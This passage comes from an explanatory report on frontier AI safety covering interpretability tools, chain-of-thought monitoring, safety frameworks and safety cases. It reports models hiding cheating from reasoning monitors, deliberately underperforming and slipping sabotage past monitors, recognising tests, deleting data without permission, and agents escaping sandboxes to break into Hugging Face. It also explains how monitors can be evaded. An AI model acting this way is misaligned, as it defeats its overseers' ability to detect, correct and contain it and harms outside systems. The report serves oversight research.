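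| Model studied | Features | Dead | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

OpenAI's training method largely solved the problem of dead features, but autoencoder reconstructions remained incomplete. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a more demanding test, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold cut in compute raises the avoidable part of the loss by roughly 40%, so the reconstruction left out a good deal of information that the model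 was using. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Feature labels can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave a high score to a label that covered every use of "stop". That label fits all the cases where the feature is active, but also many where it isn't. The problem gets worse as larger autoencoders find more specific features.

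Gao and colleagues also found that, with the number of active features held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoders grew. A developer therefore has to spend more on interpretability to understand each larger model as well as it understood the previous one.

### Tracing the steps from prompt to answer

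A list of active features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues applied a method called circuit tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a "replacement model" in which 30 million interpretable features stand in for the neurons, a technique described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others and pruned it to the most important paths. Where the replacement didn't match the original, they added "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation.

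In their introductory example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku had therefore identified the state as a step towards the answer, although a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet in another example, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before it began the second line.

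The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples were chosen from the successes. It also did not try to explain the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The results are still good evidence that models sometimes plan ahead and reason through steps they don't write out. For a safety decision, the unexplained three-quarters of prompts matter more, especially since a model's worst behaviour may occur on prompts like these.

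### Looking for hidden aims

Safety researchers mostly want to know whether a model has an aim its developer would object to, which is a narrower question than how the model works. An auditing game tests whether investigators can find such an aim. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that developers use in training, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

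Sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully designed prompts all helped the teams. The auditing game is therefore better evidence for giving auditors full access than for interpretability in particular. The teams also knew that there was something to find, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking.

A newer method works more directly on what a model might be about to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the "Jacobian lens". For a given layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations there would change the model's final activations, at the same point in the text and at every later one. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

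J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's own last step for turning activations into words gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. Averaging picks out concepts the model is generally ready to put into words, whether or not it does so this time. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

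Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. The lists included "reward" and "bias" for a model that pandered to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that a model had recognised the test without mentioning it. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

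When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens reads, models could still write fluently and make routine inferences, but they struggled with more complex reasoning. If this holds generally, a model would have difficulty working out an elaborate plan without leaving traces the lens could detect, which could make the lens useful for oversight. But the lens mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it misses most of a model's features. The tests for hidden aims also used deliberately planted flaws. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside commentary, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on independent checking.

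### The 2027 goal and its sceptics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers were racing to understand models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He set his company the goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027.

By then a team at Google DeepMind had already lost confidence in the leading method, sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cut-off. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders, partly because they had also disappointed on other practical tasks, such as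 making a model forget something.

Other groups found similar weaknesses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched the apparent successes of autoencoders with simpler methods, though they did not rule out that autoencoders could be useful on other tasks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features are informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, which would explain nothing about the model.

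The comparison with probes is slightly unfair to autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of the problem it detects. Developers have plenty of harmful prompts to train a probe on, but they have no examples of a problem nobody has thought of. An autoencoder might reveal a feature that leads someone to investigate such a problem. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them for exploration. Success at exploration is hard to measure, though, and after two years of work on large models one would hope for more discoveries that other methods had missed.

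In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, described giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work that researchers can check on a concrete safety task. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering of the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

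System cards have used internal evidence in roughly the same way. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to check whether a good result on an ordinary behavioural test would still hold. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to the chain of thought that the company is still investigating. Neither developer claimed in these cases to understand its models well enough to do without behavioural tests.

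Judging by the published evidence, Amodei's goal had not been met by late 2026. It is also hard to say what would count as meeting it, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can measure whether a method finds "most" problems only on models with planted flaws, and they need a lot of those. If auditors found eight of ten planted flaws, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The planted flaws would also have to resemble those that training produces by accident, which is difficult to show.

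### Why written reasoning is cheap evidence

A person can read a chain of thought without special tools, and a second model can search millions of transcripts for signs of cheating or sabotage. A written plan to disable a test is much easier to interpret than 30 million feature strengths. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It has since extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, which it says takes significant compute.

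Developers can trust written reasoning to some extent, mainly because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do long division on paper. The reasoning that matters for a hard enough task therefore has to appear in the text, but on easy tasks the model may not need the text to reach its answer.

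*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, describes the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought as a "new and fragile" opportunity. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Gizmodo notes that they included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Little more than a year later, OpenAI reported a sharp decline in monitorability.

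### What makes it unfaithful

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sometimes the model settles on an answer before writing any reasoning, then writes steps that lead to it. Anthropic's researchers saw this when they used circuit tracing on a mathematics problem. One commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's post about the research, compared this to how the model writes a rhyming couplet, since in both cases it picks the ending and then writes towards it.

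A model's chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, the testers added a patient's opinion to some of the health questions they gave Astra. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought often looked independent of that opinion. Doctors do this too, and it needn't involve intent to deceive, but a monitor reading the chain of thought would still miss the influence.

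A model might word its reasoning to suit whoever is reading. Training can accidentally teach it to do this, which is why many researchers advise against rewarding or penalising the chain of thought. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its tasks and writes about it in nine cases out of ten. A monitor that reads the reasoning will flag 9% of tasks. If the developer penalises the model for each flag, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less. If it keeps cheating as often but mentions only one case in ten, flags fall to 1%, and the developer has lost its best way of detecting the cheating. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that heavy training of this kind on coding tasks had produced a model that hid its intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

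Developers can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning, for example by rewarding short reasoning to save money, or by rewarding polished final answers in a way that changes the style of the reasoning before them. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought, but training may still have shaped them in other ways.

### How researchers measure monitorability

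In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose two measures that developers can apply to reasoning they already have: legibility, or whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to produce the same answer. A second model scores both. The researchers checked the scorer on chains of thought they had deliberately degraded, then found high monitorability in several leading models on difficult benchmarks. They present the method as a measure of ordinary reasoning, and it can't show whether a model trying to mislead its monitor would succeed.

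OpenAI uses a suite of tests that Melody Guan and colleagues developed there in 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what happened. Depending on the test, the question is about whether a hint or other change to the task influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model took, or a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

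Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, since a larger model often needs to write less to solve the same problem. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform about as well as a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, although it used more compute in total. A developer could use the smaller model this way for its most sensitive internal work, but not for tasks that only the largest model can complete.

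### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the details for monitors with access to different information.

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows in longer reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
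| Chain of thought and actions | Generally lower |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out information the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests but persisted in others, including the one with patients' opinions. The improvement for monitors that saw only actions is less encouraging than it looks, because part of it came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them more clumsily. Astra also referred to influences more openly in some of its final answers.

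Astra can also complete longer tasks without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length may have grown about tenfold. This is the most worrying finding for larger models in general, because the case for monitoring depends on models needing to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. As models improve, fewer tasks require this.

OpenAI also measures "controllability", or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A low score is good because a model that can't control its reasoning will probably struggle to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol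 and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When asked not to think about a trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. But a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt in one sabotage evaluation. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be largely limited to harmful tasks that the model can do without written reasoning.

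These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to misbehave, and the company stresses that Astra respects security and safety limits better than Sol does. But some of the evidence for this also depends on monitors. If Astra is harder to monitor, missed misbehaviour could account for part of its lower count of serious flags in the simulated coding tasks (34, against 73 for Sol). To explain the whole gap, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour at less than half the rate it catches Sol's. That seems unlikely for the conspicuous actions on the list, such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can usually spot from the action alone, but it would be more plausible for subtle sabotage.

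OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose. Unlike in earlier models, it increased markedly during reinforcement learning, alongside the ability to work without written reasoning. Outsiders suspected that the architecture was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass text through some of the same layers repeatedly and so allow more silent computation per token. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference in controllability. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

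*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for its current uses within a year. The forecast is based on one model's results, and OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the trend. The company has said it will not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it had not specified that limit when it published the card.

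### What each method could support in a release decision

Autoencoders and circuit tracing help developers investigate a particular concern. If a model produces suspicious code, for example, they can look for the features behind it and test whether changing those features changes the code. Finding a problem can justify delaying a release, but failing to find one should carry very little weight, because these methods miss most of what goes on in the model.

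Probes suit problems that a developer can already describe. They take little enough compute to run on every request, and the developer can measure how often they miss known examples. Steering and the Jacobian lens can help establish whether good test results depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. If misbehaviour rises when the developer suppresses that recognition, the original results shouldn't count in favour of release.

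Chain-of-thought monitoring can support the stronger claim that the model could not carry out certain kinds of harmful plan without writing something a monitor would catch. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), the model must write out its reasoning when a dangerous task requires it, in a form the monitor can understand, or the developer must have a reliable way of extracting such reasoning. The written reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful. For instance, the model may reason silently about harmless tasks.

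A developer can test the first condition by turning the chain of thought off and having the model attempt the dangerous tasks. If the model fails without written reasoning and succeeds with it, a monitor can read the reasoning the model needs for those tasks. If the model succeeds without it, the developer needs to rely on monitoring actions, limiting what the model can access, or keeping it from that kind of work. The developer has to repeat this test for every new model, because Astra's progress without written reasoning means last year's result may no longer hold. The developer also has to test the monitor against a model instructed to evade it, because good results on ordinary reasoning are weak evidence that the monitor will catch evasion.

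## What should be in place before training, internal use and release?

Tests and monitoring make a model safer only if its developer acts on the results. Companies set out how they will act in frontier safety frameworks, which have tended to focus on the decision to release a model. But in 2026, the most serious known incidents happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI now asks for evidence of safety before it continues training a model or gives it to staff.

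### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are built on a developer's promise to have certain safeguards ready if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. For example, if a model could help an inexperienced person make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block requests for that kind of help and protect the weights from theft by organised criminals before releasing the model.

People who disagree about what future models will be able to do can still agree on such a promise. Someone who doubts that models will ever help with weapons loses little by accepting the safeguards, because they don't expect any model to trigger them. The developer also makes the promise before it has a finished model to sell and therefore a reason to play down the danger.

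Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, using classifiers that screen both prompts and answers. Anthropic credits the policy with driving this work, a claim outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

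Some safety frameworks describe safeguards without stating what level of capability would require them. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison included safeguards against misuse, and eleven covered the security of model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. The three without thresholds were from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine policies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

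An if-then commitment also requires developers to recognise when a model has reached a threshold and to build the necessary safeguards, and both tasks become harder as models improve. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of this problem by asking developers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. Otherwise a company could pass its highest threshold and have no plan for the next model.

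### How the three leading frameworks differ

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.3, in force since 26 May 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is at version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The table uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version in METR's comparison.

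| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Include novel chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Security of weights | Company goals, plus stricter measures recommended for the whole industry | Security controls during development from High upwards | Protection against more sophisticated thieves as abilities grow |
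| Misuse safeguards | Classifiers on prompts and answers | Effective safeguards before a High model's deployment | Restrictions on access and on the model's behaviour |
| Misalignment | Published reports on overall risk and on sabotage | Evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, added in 2026 | Its own capability levels |
| Who decides | The company; a trust can request outside review | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal safety and compliance councils |

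OpenAI requires safeguards at different stages for its two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it. A Critical model creates a new kind of severe threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

The companies differ most in how they handle misalignment. Google DeepMind sets capability levels for it, as it does for weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a case that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. OpenAI's newer requirements focus more directly on how the model behaves. A capability level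 can only establish that a model could evade its overseers, so developers also need behavioural evidence about whether it would try. Behavioural evidence is not enough by itself, because a very capable model can hide its tendencies and a well-behaved one may change with further training.

OpenAI staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, but according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, leadership makes the decision. Google DeepMind's councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, gained the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Insiders still make the final decision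 at all three companies, which is why outside audits have become a separate dispute.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk doesn't rise, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That condition could turn out to be weak, because once one unsafe model is available, a second adds less risk than the first did. A company under commercial pressure could therefore argue that its own release makes little difference.

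### Protecting the weights

Most misuse safeguards run on the developer's servers, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitors that flag suspicious accounts, and the ability to ban users. A thief who copies the weights bypasses all of them and can also fine-tune the model to undo its refusal training. The developer can't recall the copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

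In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Several people would have to authorise access to the weights, and access would be temporary and limited to what the task required. Researchers would get tools that let them work without handling the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights in its systems to detect anyone who accessed them. It also planned to track all software in use and search its offices for listening devices.

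Such a standard also has to specify which thieves it is meant to stop. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Few companies could stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal, but narrowing a standard also makes it easier to meet.

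A company acting alone may be unable to reach the highest level of security. The research institute RAND describes a standard, SL5, that aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. As Anthropic notes, RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. If a company's framework required SL5 for a future model, the company could therefore comply only by stopping.

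### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic gave this problem as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Another reason was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, and it concluded that uncertain results make a weak case for action.

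Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the stricter measures it believes the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now sets out the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public targets that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects into unprecedented levels of information security. Another was to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. On 2 April,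 five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and finished a report on its data retention policies. Launching a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce, and the company has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

The other addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months with some redactions. In each report, Anthropic must explain how the models' abilities, the plausible routes to harm and the current safeguards fit together, and estimate the overall risk. It must also describe the gaps between its own practices and what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with little or no redaction.

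Version 3 is easier to comply with than its predecessors. Outsiders can judge compliance with a fixed requirement by asking whether the company had the safeguards when it launched the model. A missed roadmap goal has no set consequence, and Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's old promise to pause. But a fixed requirement offers little protection if nobody can tell when it applies. A Risk Report can describe a model that falls just short of a threshold, whereas an if-then rule would treat that model the same as a harmless one. The new approach depends on customers, governments or the company's own trustees responding to a bad report.

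### Two threshold decisions: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI used its if-then rule in August 2026, while testing Astra. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it decided to apply stricter controls because of the doubt.

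These included isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools the model could reach, stronger encryption of its weights and more monitoring. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before deployment. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical level. It then released Astra with the strongest cyber functions restricted.

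OpenAI handled the uncertainty cautiously, but its safeguards were late under its own framework, which calls for them while a Critical model is being developed. The company discovered how capable Astra was through testing when the model was already largely developed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the standard. A developer can avoid this delay by preparing the next level's safeguards as soon as a model reaches the current level, though it will sometimes pay for protection that the next model doesn't need.

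Restricting a model's functions at release also deals with only some of the danger. It makes misuse by customers harder, but it does not make the weights less valuable to a thief or limit the model's abilities inside the company.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached one of the company's chemical and biological thresholds but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. The safeguards for the first threshold therefore applied, but the stricter measures for the second did not. The May revision to the second threshold means this judgement is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

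When the evidence is unclear, a developer can apply stricter safeguards unless it can rule out that a model has reached the threshold, or it can wait for evidence that the model has. OpenAI took the first approach with Astra, and Anthropic reports having taken a precautionary approach in ambiguous cases. If tests become harder to interpret, the first approach will lead to unnecessary safeguards on more harmless models, while the second will miss a larger number of dangerous ones. When the potential harm is severe, applying unnecessary safeguards is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous model.

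### Why attention moved to the period before release

In January 2025, METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that during training or internal use, agents could sabotage a company's research or copy their own weights to outside computers. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product to release.

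An incident in July 2026 supported the argument. While OpenAI was measuring one of its models' capabilities, an agent left its test environment and reached the internet. It contacted other agents, and together they broke into Hugging Face's systems and accessed private data. According to *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the model at the centre of the incident was Internal Model 1, which OpenAI used only for research. A safety review before public release would therefore not have covered it.

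After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations the company had misconfigured. Google and Meta have also disclosed that models escaped their tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

The same article suggests that pressure to release models affected how carefully OpenAI tested them. Months before the July incident, two employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told The New York Times that OpenAI added no further security measures. A company spokesperson said OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal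 channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

OpenAI's written policies also had a gap here. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework's risk assessments cover released models and some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. It is unclear whether they would have covered a capability test of a research-only model. By August, OpenAI was describing the problem much more broadly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes the company's statement that "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

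### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries and ask how it should apply to frontier AI. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer must also explain why the evidence justifies going ahead, which a list of test results does not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to justify decisions to develop a system in this way, as well as decisions to deploy it.

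On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning deserves particular attention because a task that rewards cheating will teach the model to cheat.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives the guidelines' main recommendations on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should use agents and people to find and repair flawed training tasks, and adjust the automated graders to penalise cheating. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training puts no direct pressure on it. Developers should also track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level at which they will not proceed. They should use partly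 trained versions of the same model to attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run), and keep records that agents cannot alter.

OpenAI also proposes rules about who has to approve the safety case, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not write the case looks for its weaknesses and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole. Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true. OpenAI was still introducing these rules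 internally when it published them.

### What a safety case might contain

OpenAI's public statements are enough for a small example. Suppose the main claim is that a training run will not lead a model to damage computers outside the company. The case for it might rest on four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the live internet | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandbox, and engineers fix the gaps they find | On 20 September a model in training got out through a network misconfiguration |
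| If it gets out, monitors will alert staff in time | In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape | The replay covers a known incident; another attack may look different |
| Staff can stop the model quickly | A central control stops further output within 35 seconds of an order | Someone has to give the order, and stopping the model doesn't undo its earlier actions |
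| The model is unlikely to try | Partly trained versions passed alignment tests | The model may have recognised the tests, and further training may change it |

The second and third claims have the most specific evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the July incident, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and the break-in at Hugging Face. With the new monitors, staff would have received an alert after about half an hour. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would stop the agents roughly an hour after their escape, more than 29 hours before the break-in. The response to the September escape was faster. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing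 the alert three minutes later.

This margin depends on how fast the agents work. A model that could do in one hour what took the July agents 30 hours would leave no time to respond, even if the monitors worked as before. A good safety case would state this assumption, so that reviewers know to reject the same argument for a much faster model.

The supporting claims also depend on one another. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one training run out of 100, and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the actual escapes, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 200, ten times as often. When the same ability can defeat several layers of protection, adding layers reduces risk by less than multiplying their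 failure rates suggests.

### Can AI support the rigour of an aviation safety case?

Critics of this approach can point out that an aircraft manufacturer knows far more about its product than an AI developer does. Engineers can test a part until it breaks, measure how often it fails and combine the results into an estimate for the whole aircraft. The design changes little after approval. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and reinforcement learning changes the model during the period the safety case is supposed to cover. A model can also become better at defeating its own safety systems, which an aircraft can't. OpenAI concedes much of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

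The objection is right about numerical guarantees. Companies do few frontier training runs, and each differs from the last. Ten runs without an escape would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true escape rate of up to 26% per run. Evidence like this can't support a safety case that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million.

A safety case can still be useful without such a number. The example above depends on the agents' speed and on monitors that catch skilled escapes, and neither would be obvious from a list of test scores. Because a safety case applies to a stated context, a developer with weak evidence can also make a more modest claim. If it can't show that a model is safe with internet access, it can train the model without that access, as OpenAI has done for its frontier training. Engineers know better how to test whether a model is cut off from the internet than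 whether it is safe with access. Some models will need wide access to be useful, which limits this approach, but it gives the developer an alternative to cancelling the run or overstating the evidence.

A greater danger is that the document creates unearned confidence. The people who write it usually want the run to go ahead, and reviewers may approve a long, well-organised case without checking its weakest claim. The dissent report is a sensible response because it makes finding flaws somebody's job. Before the July incident, it would have given the two worried employees a formal place to record their concerns and a right to an answer, but not the power to stop the tests, because only senior leaders have a veto. If those leaders are also responsible for meeting the release date, they may not use it when it is most needed. OpenAI's plan to include responsibility for the safety case in senior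 leaders' performance reviews could help, as long as missing a deadline for safety reasons doesn't count against them more.

### From training to internal use to release

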